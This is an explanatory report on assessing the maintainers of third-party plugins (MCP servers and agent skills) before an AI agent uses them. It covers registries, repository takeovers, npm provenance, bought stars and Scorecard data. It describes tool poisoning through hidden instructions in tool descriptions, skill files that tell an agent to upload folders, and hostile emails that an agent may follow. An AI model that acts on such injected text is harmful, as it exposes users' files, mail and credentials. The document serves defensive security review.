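# Assessing the maintainers of third-party plugins before an AI agent may use them

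## What a plugin is and what an agent grants it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as one that reads a file or runs a command, and using each result to choose the next step. Most agents ship with a few basic tools and gain the rest from plugins, which are components that outside developers write and publish. A plugin can give an agent access to a mailbox, a database or a web browser, or supply a written procedure for filling in tax forms. Plugins carry the usual risks of third-party software, plus an additional risk because they supply text that the agent acts on as well as code that it runs. Much of that risk depends on the plugin's maintainers, the people who write, review and repair it.

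Most plugins are either MCP servers or agent skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Extensions for coding agents raise the same questions.

### Installing an MCP server

The setup guide from Model Context Protocol, the project that maintains the standard, shows new users how to install the Filesystem Server, which lets the Claude desktop app read, create, move and search for files. In a configuration file, the user enters the command `npx`, followed by the option `-y`, the name of a package and the folders that the server may access. After a restart, `npx` downloads the package from npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, and runs it. The `-y` option skips the question of whether to install. The app then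 starts the server at every launch. The configuration doesn't specify a version. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a similar command for a browser plugin, but with a package name that ends in `@latest`, so the user gets whichever version is newest.

The app then requests the server's list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs, all of which go into the model's context, the text it processes before choosing an action. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several classes of vulnerability to this step, because the model treats the descriptions as trusted context and they shape the commands that follow. An instruction hidden in a description can steer the agent even if the tool's code is harmless, an attack researchers call tool poisoning.

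The server runs as the user and, according to the setup guide, "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". Only the server's own code enforces the list of folders it may access. *Connect to local MCP servers*, a third-party guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, correctly calls such a list an implementation agreement and not an operating-system sandbox. The desktop app asks for approval before each file operation the model requests, but the server is an ordinary program that is already running before the first prompt appears, and it can open a file or a network connection without approval.

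A program has what security engineers call ambient authority when it can use whatever its account can reach, whether or not the task calls for it. On a typical developer's machine, that includes source code, saved logins and the keys to other computers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires apps that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get consent, but it only recommends running the server in a sandbox with minimal access.

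A user connects an agent to a remote MCP server by giving it a web address, without downloading anything. The server's code runs on a machine that somebody else operates, often a rented cloud service. That code can't read the user's disk, which removes the largest local risk. But the operator receives everything the agent sends in its requests, and often holds an access token, a credential that lets the server act on the user's mail, files or database. The MCP project's security guidance describes how such tokens end up with too many permissions. The server advertises every permission it supports, the agent's software requests them all, and anyone who steals the token can use all of them. The operator can also replace the code at any time without the user installing or noticing anything.

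Outsiders can't easily tell how well operators guard these machines, but the available measurements suggest that protection is poor. Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard sign-in method for such services. The share without OAuth may well be lower across all remote servers, since outsiders can more easily test servers that admit strangers.

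### Installing a skill

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines skills as "organized folders of instructions, scripts, and resources". The Agent Skills *Specification* requires a skill to contain only one file, `SKILL.md`, which starts with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in any format. Installing a skill only requires putting its folder where the agent looks for skills.

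*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill for handling PDF files in three stages. At startup, the agent places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user request. When the user later mentions a PDF, the model identifies the skill as relevant from its description, and the agent reads all of `SKILL.md` into the context. If the instructions require it, the agent then opens further files or runs a script such as `extract.py`. Only the script's output enters the context, so the model relies on the result without processing the code that produced it.

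On most marketplaces, though, few skills contain scripts. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills for *Context Matters* and found scripts in 12 to 16% of those from GitHub and two marketplaces, and in 44% of those from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The rest can help or harm only through their written instructions.

Li and colleagues point out that a skill's instructions enter the context as an extension of the system prompt, with nothing to mark them as untrusted. They compare this with databases, where programmers prevent a well-known attack by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database doesn't run the data as a command. A skill has only one channel, so if `SKILL.md` contains a line telling the agent to upload a folder, that line arrives in the same form as the line about extracting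 tables. When a skill contradicts the user, some models will refuse an instruction that others carry out.

Reading the file before installing it is of limited help, because a reviewer can read every line and still be unable to list what the agent will do. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a skill is closer to advice than to a program. The model decides at run time which tools to call, and the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

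What a skill can access depends on the product that loads it. Li and colleagues note that the same `SKILL.md` runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and, by default, with the user's full local access in Claude Code, which now offers optional isolation. A skill's author can list the tools it expects to use, but only some products enforce that list. A skill can therefore be called safe enough only for a given agent with given settings.

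### Registries and marketplaces

Users find plugins through registries and marketplaces, which list them by name. Some host the plugin files, and others only link to them. ClawHub hosts its skills. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills stored in outside code repositories, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. The official MCP Registry also links to code stored elsewhere. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, its entry for a weather server links to a package hosted on npm.

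A service that hosts files can scan exactly what it will distribute, and can withdraw it. A service that only links to files stored elsewhere has less control, because those files can change or disappear after listing. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills that were no longer in the repositories where the marketplaces said they were. Delisting also doesn't remove the files, so if the MCP Registry drops a malicious entry, the package remains on npm until npm removes it.

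The MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2025) described its contents as self-reported information from server maintainers. After publication, community members flag spam, malware or impersonation, and the registry's staff remove it. Entries also lack tool definitions, the text that will reach the model. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions in any of them, because the format has no place for them.

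Plugin registries are large and still growing. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracks the official MCP Registry over 89 days, during which it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. The rate of new listings had fallen well below its spring peak by June, but *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the total above 85,000 in November.

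| Service | What it lists | Hosts or points | Entries | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | MCP servers | Points | 21,643 | August 2026 | Kraishan |
| ClawHub | Skills | Hosts | over 85,000 | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skills.sh | Skills | Points | 86,800 | March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | Skills | Points | 36,109 | March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
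| SkillsMP | `SKILL.md` files | Indexes | over 4 million | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |

Adding these up would overcount, since the same skill often appears in several places. Many skills also bypass marketplaces. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructed 2,193,119 cases of a GitHub repository adopting a skill, and describes a supply chain with no registry, version numbers or provenance (verifiable evidence of where a copy came from). One web design skill reached 972 adopters through twelve generations of copying. Someone at the end of such a chain may not know who maintains the skill.

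### The trust boundary and admission

A trust boundary separates the components an agent trusts from those it does not. Installing a plugin puts it on the trusted side, where the agent uses its own access to act on the plugin's code and text.

An employee might want an agent on a work laptop to sort incoming mail. The Model Context Protocol documentation has a suitable sample registry entry for version 1.0.0 of an npm email package that runs locally. Before installation, the boundary encloses the agent software, the employee's requests and any instructions the company has set. Afterward, it also encloses the plugin's code, which runs under the employee's account, and the plugin's tool descriptions, which the model reads. The plugin needs access to a mailbox, but the account it runs under can also open client spreadsheets, the company's source code and the browser's saved logins.

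Admission is the decision to let a particular version of a plugin inside the boundary with stated access. For the email plugin, a company might admit version 1.0.0 with a token that can read mail and save drafts but not send, inside a container with no access to the rest of the disk. Version 1.0.1 would need a separate decision. This is stricter than what agents do by default. For skills, Li and colleagues found that one approval at installation covers all later sessions and attaches to the skill's identity, so anyone who later edits the files inherits it.

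Incoming emails are in principle outside the boundary, because the plugin only fetches what strangers wrote. But Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context, where the model has to tell them apart unaided. A non-malicious email plugin can therefore deliver a hostile message that the agent follows. The admission process can limit the consequences by restricting access, but it can't ensure that the model reliably recognizes untrusted material.

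### How a maintainer can fail the user

A maintainer may be malicious from the start. In February 2026, the ClawHavoc campaign used at least 1,184 skills on one marketplace to steal credentials, according to figures collected by Li and colleagues. In the email plugin, a single malicious line of code could copy each message to another address. The most useful evidence for judging this risk is which person or company controls the publishing account, whether they have anything to lose, and what they have released before. This evidence is weakest for new publishers because a record takes time to build. Signs of activity help little because a determined attacker can fake them. Patching history helps even less, since someone who plants a backdoor may still fix ordinary bugs promptly.

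An honest maintainer can also lose control of the plugin. An attacker who steals the password to a publishing account, or takes over the repository to which a marketplace points, can send new code to everyone who already trusts the plugin. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories open to such a takeover. Marketplaces listed 121 skills from them, including one with more than 1,000 recorded installations. Evidence of control matters here too, but it needs to show who besides the maintainer could publish a release. Activity also matters, because an abandoned project has nobody to notice a takeover. A clean record provides little assurance, since everything in it dates from before the takeover.

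A far less dramatic risk is a maintainer who leaves flaws unrepaired. Padilla found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in tests, including ways to run commands on a server's database and to read files outside the permitted folder. Nothing suggests that the developers put them there on purpose. Public notices of such flaws, called advisories, usually carry a CVE number from the shared international catalog of vulnerabilities, a GHSA number from GitHub's advisory database, or both. When Padilla wrote, 19 of the 68 advisories were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo, which gives maintainers time to repair a flaw before attackers can read about it. Users most need to know how quickly the maintainer has fixed earlier flaws and whether anyone is still active enough to fix the next one. Knowing who controls the plugin is less useful here, because even a reputable company can be slow to make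 repairs.

Precautions against one failure can make another worse. For example, staying on a reviewed version of a plugin protects the user if an attacker later takes over the publishing account, but it also keeps every flaw the maintainer has fixed since that version.

Evidence about access is relevant to all three failures, but unlike the other evidence, it mainly shows how much damage they could do. If the email plugin has only its read-and-draft token and its container, then a malicious author, a thief with the author's password or an attacker exploiting an old bug can read the employee's mail, but can't get the source code unless somebody has emailed it. A request for far more access than the job requires is also a warning about the maintainer's motives or care.

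## Who controls the plugin

A registry lists a plugin under one name, but several parties can change the code that runs under that name. For the email plugin, they are the account that posted the registry entry, the owner of the source code repository, everyone allowed to release the npm package, the automated service that builds it, and the maintainers of every package it relies on. If the plugin runs remotely, the owner of the web domain can change it too. An attacker needs control of only one of these, so a reviewer should record a person or organization for each.

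### The account behind the name

Names in the official MCP Registry start with the publisher's GitHub account or web domain, in reversed form. The Model Context Protocol guide to authentication gives the example `io.github.alice/weather-server`, which only someone logged in to GitHub as alice can publish. To use a name that starts with `com.example`, the publisher must prove control of example.com by placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then signing in with the matching private key. Only an Owner of a GitHub organization can publish under the organization's name, so an ordinary employee can't overwrite a server in the employer's name.

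The registry also checks that the publisher controls the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires an npm package to contain an `mcpName` field that matches its name in the registry. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* describes similar markers for Python packages and Docker images. According to the software vendor StackOne, a remote server needs no marker, but its address must be on the verified domain. These rules stop a stranger from listing somebody else's package, but they don't stop a stranger from copying its code into a new one.

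None of this establishes who the publisher is or what they intend. Anyone can open a GitHub account for free, so the check would hardly slow a campaign like ClawHavoc. The Model Context Protocol registry doesn't examine the code either, but leaves that to package stores such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings.

Skill marketplaces ask for less proof. The entries for them below date from March 2026.

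| Service | What a publisher must prove | Where the user's copy comes from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain, and of the package | A package store such as npm, or a remote server | Model Context Protocol |
| ClawHub | Control of a GitHub account | ClawHub | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | Control of a GitHub account | GitHub, for users of the command-line tool | Holzbauer and colleagues |
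| Skills.sh | Nothing | GitHub | Holzbauer and colleagues |

Skills.sh adds a skill when someone downloads it using the marketplace's command-line tool with usage reporting turned on, so the skill's author may not know it is listed. Li and colleagues report that the major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. OpenAI's store for ChatGPT plugins, which closed in 2024, required a review that included automated and human checks.

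A reviewer should start at the website of the company whose service the plugin uses and follow the link from there to the plugin, because anyone can write a company's name into a plugin's description. The best result is a link from the company's documentation to an entry under the company's domain. For an individual's plugin, good signs are that the person's GitHub account shows years of public work and that maintainers of other projects know them.

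Searching by product name is a poor way to find the official plugin. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 servers in six registries. On npm they found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in additions such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Many of these overlaps are probably innocent, since two people can each write a plugin for the same service, but users cannot tell from the names which one is official.

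Control of an account can pass to someone else through theft, sale or a missed domain renewal. If a company lets its domain lapse, the next buyer can publish a new key and pass the registry's check. The registry accepts any valid key that remains in the domain's records, so a former employee who kept one can keep publishing until the company deletes the matching record.

### The owner of the repository

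A link to code on GitHub contains an account name and a repository name, such as `alice/email-plugin`. If alice renames the account, GitHub forwards old links to the new address but lets anyone register the old name. If someone registers it and creates a repository called `email-plugin`, the forwarding stops and every old link leads to the new owner's files. GitHub prevents this for popular projects by retiring their names, but few skills are popular enough to qualify. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, gives the threshold as more than 100 clones, or full copies, in the week before the owner renames or deletes the account.

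Holzbauer and colleagues measured the danger in a March 2026 study of 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They identified duplicates by comparing content hashes, collected the marketplaces' own scan reports and ran two more scanners, one from Cisco and one built on a language model. They then drew a random sample of 3,000 from the skills that both of these scanners flagged and checked whether the surrounding project explained the suspicious behavior.

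To look for possible takeovers, the researchers registered abandoned account names and entered the old repository names to see whether GitHub would accept them. They did not create the repositories, because that would have broken the existing links. GitHub would have accepted all seven repository names mentioned earlier. Five of these repositories accounted for 77 of the 121 affected skills, all on Skills.sh, and the other two for 44 on SkillsDirectory. Most of the skills had few users; those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The search undercounts the problem because the researchers had to register each account by hand and only tried repositories with at least five GitHub stars. They have kept the account names so that nobody else can take them.

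If a stranger takes over a skill's original repository, users of Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory are exposed because they get whatever is at the listed address when they install the skill. ClawHub distributes its own copy, which the takeover doesn't change. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the other two marketplaces also distribute skills directly. Hosting doesn't protect against stolen logins, though. ClawHub relies on GitHub accounts, so someone who stole a publisher's GitHub password could presumably upload a new version there.

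MCP servers have the same weakness. In four registries that link to code elsewhere, Li and Gao found 212 servers whose owner had deleted the GitHub account and 304 whose owner had renamed it. The old account name was available in every case. They didn't test whether GitHub would also accept the old repository name, so the number of servers an attacker could take over is probably lower. In 139 cases, a server of the same name was also listed under the developer's new account, so users saw two entries, the older of which was open to takeover.

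To check for this, a reviewer can open the repository link and see whether the address changes. If it does, the owner has moved the project, and the user should install from the new address. Ideally, the repository is at exactly the address in the registry and belongs to the person or company already identified. It also helps to record the numeric IDs of the repository and its owner. As Zorz explains, GitHub assigns these permanently, so they survive renaming. If a stranger recreates an abandoned repository, both IDs will be new. If the owner hands the project to somebody else, the repository ID stays the same but the owner ID changes.

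### The people who can release a version

The repository's owner may not be the only person who can release the plugin. npm keeps a separate list of the accounts that can publish each package, which anyone can view by running `npm owner ls` followed by the package's name. Ideally, the list is short and everyone on it also appears in the project's history. If it includes a recent addition or someone nobody can identify, the reviewer should ask the maintainers about them.

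Two older attacks on ordinary software show how much this list can reveal. In 2018, event-stream was a small JavaScript package with around two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and gave the publishing rights to a stranger called right9ctrl, who had offered by email to take over. In September, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream. A malicious version of flatmap-stream came out in October, with code to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet app. Developers identified the attack only in late November.

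Anyone comparing the list of publishers before and after the handover would have seen the change at once. The new dependency was also publicly visible, and it had an unknown author and almost no other users. Comparing the files on npm with the public source code would have exposed the theft, because the malicious code was only in the npm copy. Checks on Tarr's reputation or the package's popularity would have found nothing wrong. Stronger passwords wouldn't have helped either, since Tarr gave the publishing rights away.

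The attack on xz-utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, took much longer. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the tired sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was making releases by 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could let its owner run commands on other people's machines through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

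Here, the list of people with release rights would have been little use. It would have included a new name early on, but by 2024 a reviewer who looked into that name would have found two years of good work. Comparing the release with the repository would have helped somewhat, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive. The rest was in the repository, disguised as test data. A reviewer could also have asked whether anyone had met Jia Tan or knew of an employer. The answer was apparently no, but it would be the same for many honest volunteers, and rejecting them all would rule out a lot of good software. When a sole maintainer has just accepted help from a stranger, restricting the plugin's access makes more sense than rejecting it.

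Developers can also give away release rights by accident. The registry mcp.so displays setup examples that developers submit. Its template includes a space for a GitHub token, and some developers pasted in their own. Li and Gao searched 5,659 of these examples and found nine tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Such a token can let a stranger change the developer's public repositories.

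A person with release rights on npm can change which release users receive by moving a label, without publishing anything. For example, they could point the label behind `@latest` in an install command back to an old release with a known flaw. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes how automated release systems can also move these labels, but only if the maintainer turns this on.

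A reviewer can ask whether a project uses staged publishing, a newer npm feature described in The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*. Each release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone. Someone with only a stolen token could submit a release but not approve it. Staged publishing would not have stopped the event-stream or xz-utils attacks, because the attackers were maintainers and could have approved their own releases.

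### The build system and its signed record

Many projects release software through an automated service such as GitHub Actions, which builds the package from the source code and publishes it to npm. Anyone who controls that service can add code to the package that isn't in the repository. Trusted publishing and signed provenance both address this risk.

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file (the script that runs the release) may publish a package (GitHub, 2025). When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed token, and npm exchanges the token for a credential that expires within minutes. The project therefore has no permanent publishing password for a thief to steal. npm also attaches provenance, a signed record of the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source code behind the release.

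The package's page on npm displays this provenance record, and the command `npm audit signatures` checks that it is genuine. A reviewer should then compare the record with the findings from the earlier steps. It should name the expected repository and a commit on that repository's main branch. Provenance would have made the event-stream attack harder, because the attacker would have had to put the malicious code in a public repository, where others could read it.

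Provenance shows where a release was built and from what source, but not whether its author is honest or whether the maintainers meant to release it. On June 1, 2026, attackers published versions of more than 30 Red Hat npm packages containing a worm that stole credentials, and every one had valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attackers used a maintainer's stolen account to add a fake release workflow on short-lived side branches. npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename but not the branch. The provenance correctly recorded the unusual branch, but nobody checked it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package with valid provenance that September.

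In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. According to Zorz, npm had stored the approved repository by name and ignored its permanent ID, so it had the same weakness as the skill marketplaces that link to GitHub. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish a new version of the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. The new version had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository, which a reviewer could easily have mistaken for the original because it had the same name. The provenance record also includes the repository's numeric ID, which would have revealed the switch.

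Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the approved repository had never published a version of the package. GitHub told Zorz that it had fixed the problem. An approval now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say whether it had applied the fix to older approvals already in use, and Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

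A missing provenance record can be more informative than a valid one. Endor Labs, a security company, traced a 2026 attack campaign through 1,136 malicious versions of 384 npm packages. After the first wave, the attackers mostly used stolen publishing tokens, and their releases typically had no provenance. A user who refused releases without provenance would have avoided most of those later releases. GitHub also considers it a warning sign when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing.

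There can be good reasons why a plugin has never had provenance. npm can't provide it for code in a private repository, and some careful maintainers prefer to release from their own computers. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, calls that the most secure option today if the maintainer uses strong two-factor authentication, and recommends it for security-critical packages with a small, trusted team. Requiring provenance would exclude those packages, so it makes more sense for a reviewer to ask the maintainers how they publish and to investigate if the method changes.

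### Domains and dependencies

Provenance doesn't help assess a remote MCP server, because outsiders can't see which code it runs. Remote servers are common. Kraishan found that 35.9% of the version records in the MCP Registry list a remote address. Assessing these servers depends on establishing who controls the domain and the machine behind it. The best evidence is an address on the company's main domain that the company's own documentation mentions. An address under a hosting service's shared domain shows only that somebody rented space there.

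Anyone who gains access to the domain's DNS settings or the hosting account can take control of a remote server. The server's address can also start forwarding requests to a different machine after the review. The registry's website check only requires a file at a set location on the company's site, so anyone who can upload files there, such as an outside web designer, can publish plugins in the company's name.

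A plugin that runs locally brings in other people's code. When `npx` installs the email plugin, it also downloads the packages the plugin depends on and the packages those depend on, each with its own publishers. The plugin's author may never have heard of most of these publishers. The campaign that Endor Labs traced began with packages such as keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, which together have more than 450 million downloads a week, mostly because other packages include them.

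Choosing an exact version of the plugin doesn't solve this. A package usually accepts a range of versions for each dependency, and npm picks the newest one allowed at installation. Two people who install version 1.0.0 of the email plugin a week apart can therefore end up with different code. To prevent that, a company can install the plugin once in its own folder, keep the lock file where npm records every exact version, and run the plugin from there.

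Nobody can research the people behind every dependency. Bloom estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. A realistic approach is to trace the plugin's own owners by hand and monitor the rest with software. The command `npm ls --all` lists every dependency, and a short script can flag those that have recently gained a publisher or lost their provenance. In 2018, such a script would have flagged event-stream after the handover, even for a developer who had never heard of it.

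## Maintainer activity and popularity

A reviewer who knows who controls a plugin still needs to find out whether that person is working on it. Most people judge this from the plugin's GitHub page, which shows recent changes, users' questions and the number of stars (public bookmarks from people who like the project). These signals take a minute to check, and some help show whether anyone is there to fix a problem. They are a much poorer guide to whether the code is safe, and several are easy to buy or fake.

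### The usual signals

| Signal | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recent commits (saved changes to the code) | Count them over the last 90 days | A script can make trivial commits every day |
| Releases | List the versions and dates in the registry or package store | Automated systems can publish a version for every small edit |
| Contributors | Count the people who wrote code in the past year | Git accepts any author name, and one person can run several accounts |
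| Issue replies | Time the gap between a user's report and a maintainer's first answer | Bots can answer or close reports |
| Archived status | Look for a banner on the repository page | Owners have to archive a project by hand, and many never do |
| Stars | Read the number on the repository page | Merchants sell them |
| Downloads or installs | Read the counter on the package store or marketplace | Automated builds raise the count, and so can a script |

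Most of these figures describe a whole repository, which may contain far more than the plugin. Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved 125,928 skills through Skills.sh from 9,431 repositories, an average of about 13 each. A commit to one skill makes the others in its repository look active, and a skill inside a famous project is credited with all of that project's stars. A reviewer should therefore look at the history of the plugin's own folder, which GitHub can display separately. Release counts need similar care, since Kraishan found one MCP server with 1,159 published versions.

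A marketplace listing is not evidence of activity. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 MCP servers from six marketplaces between July and September 2025. Its filter removed 8,890 of them, more than half, as empty placeholders, unchanged copies of other projects, abandoned work or entries without working code. In a manual check of 500 entries, the filter was right 93.5% of the time.

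Guo and colleagues report that 40.9% of the remaining 8,060 servers had received an update in the previous 90 days, another 37.2% had received one in the previous year, and the other 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The last figure is hard to accept because Anthropic had released the protocol only ten months before the data collection ended, so these servers would have to be older than the protocol. Some of the listings may have linked to older projects that were never MCP servers.

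### Bought stars

In a survey of developers on Stack Overflow for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 83% rated stars highly as a measure of popularity. Stars also rated higher than the other two counts on a GitHub page, forks (copies of a project) and watchers. But anyone with a GitHub account can give a star, and merchants sell them, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. The first was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within the same 30 days. A seller of fake stars can hardly avoid both patterns, because the stars have to come either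 from throwaway accounts or from accounts reused to meet delivery dates.

The search found six million suspected fake stars. The trade grew from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had suspected fake-star campaigns. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample. The names of the missing repositories suggest that most offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, probably as bait for malware. Among those still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware.

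The data end a month after the release of MCP, so they don't show how many plugins have bought stars. Bought stars may be less common among MCP servers distributed as packages, since only 229 of the 18,617 repositories with campaigns had a package in a store such as npm. That evidence doesn't apply to skills, which need no package. Most plugins also have so few stars that faking popularity is cheap. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star, so even the smallest batch usually sold would make a new server look unusually popular.

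To check a suspicious star count, a reviewer can open the list of accounts that gave the stars and see whether many of them are empty. The reviewer can also look for signs of real use, such as bug reports and proposed fixes, which are considerably harder to fake than stars. He et al. found that accounts in star campaigns rarely produced these. Such activity has probably become easier to fake since 2024, because an AI agent can now write plausible bug reports and replies in bulk.

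### What Scorecard results predict

Scorecard is a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation. It runs 18 automated checks on a repository, scores each from 0 to 10 and combines them into a weighted average. For example, it checks whether a second person reviews changes and whether the project says how to report a vulnerability. It also checks whether the project uses tools that assess the quality of its code, but *DCI* (2026), a proposal for a rival index, points out that Scorecard doesn't assess that quality directly.

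One of the checks, Maintained, measures activity. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. Scorecard adds up the commits of the last 90 days and the issues or comments from the project's own team. It then divides the total by 12.86, the number of weeks in 90 days, multiplies by 10 and caps the result at 10. If the email plugin had six commits and its owner had answered users on two different days, its score would be 10 × 8 ÷ 12.86, which rounds to 6.

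The formula counts commits regardless of how they are spread over time, so 13 small edits in one afternoon give a repository full marks for the next three months. It also gives a score of 0 to any repository that is archived or less than 90 days old, so a new plugin's low score may only reflect its age.

Low totals are also common among respectable projects. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median score of 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains some of the most widely used free software, and 2.9 for scientific software. A reviewer should look at Scorecard's individual checks and distinguish a 0, which means the project failed the check, from a -1, which means the check was inconclusive.

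Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether high totals go with fewer vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,422 npm and Python packages. The checks accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities, and each extra point in the total was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. This is most likely because people find more flaws in software that many others use and test, and these packages averaged 72 million downloads. The sample included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study couldn't show whether good practices help a project avoid having any.

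A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found the opposite. It examined 146,951 npm packages and counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in the packages' dependencies. Packages with higher Scorecard totals tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities. This is partly true by construction, because the total normally includes a check that deducts a point for each unfixed vulnerability, and the study took its vulnerability counts from that same check.

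The results for individual checks don't have this problem. Twelve of them together accounted for 38% of the variation in open vulnerabilities, and the code review and Maintained checks were the most informative. When Zahan and Williams compared packages of similar size, age and popularity, the better-maintained ones had fewer open vulnerabilities, though their maintainers were no quicker to replace dependencies with known flaws. Packages with more code review had more open vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

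### A census of MCP servers

The best evidence on MCP servers comes from Kraishan's census of September 2026. It starts from all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August. Of these, 17,190 had a usable link to a GitHub repository, and Kraishan could fetch code for 14,353. A scanner then searched up to 40 files per repository for 31 text patterns, each a sign of one of eight kinds of weakness. It reported at least one weakness in 15.2% of the servers and at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1%.

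A text pattern can match harmless code, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand, with a single reviewer. Of these, 165 were real, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, where an attacker can slip commands into a tool's input. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of servers with a high-severity finding from 11.1% to about 7.6%, which implies that roughly two-thirds of those findings were real, somewhat more than the 56% overall.

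Kraishan then tested which visible properties of a server are associated with a high-severity finding, using logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Property | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
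|---|---|---|
| Stars (per log unit) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Number of files (per log unit) | 1.94 | 1.81 to 2.09 |
| Age of the repository (per log unit) | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| Archived | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |
| Updated within 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Has a license | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

The last two intervals include 1, so the data don't show that recent updates or a license make any difference. In the first three rows, one log unit means multiplying by about 2.7. Going from no stars to 1,000 is about 6.9 log units, which multiplies the odds by 0.78 to the power of 6.9, or about 0.18. But popular servers also tend to have more code, and having ten times as many files (2.3 log units) multiplies the odds by about 4.6. Together, the two changes multiply the odds by about 0.83, so the extra files cancel most of the apparent protection from stars.

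If a server with no stars has an 11% chance of a high-severity finding, the same server with 1,000 stars and nothing else changed would have about a 2% chance. With 1,000 stars and ten times as many files, its chance would be about 9%. A reviewer who sees only the star count could easily mistake the larger server for the smaller one. The effect of size is partly an artifact, though, because more files give the scanner more text in which to find a match, real or false.

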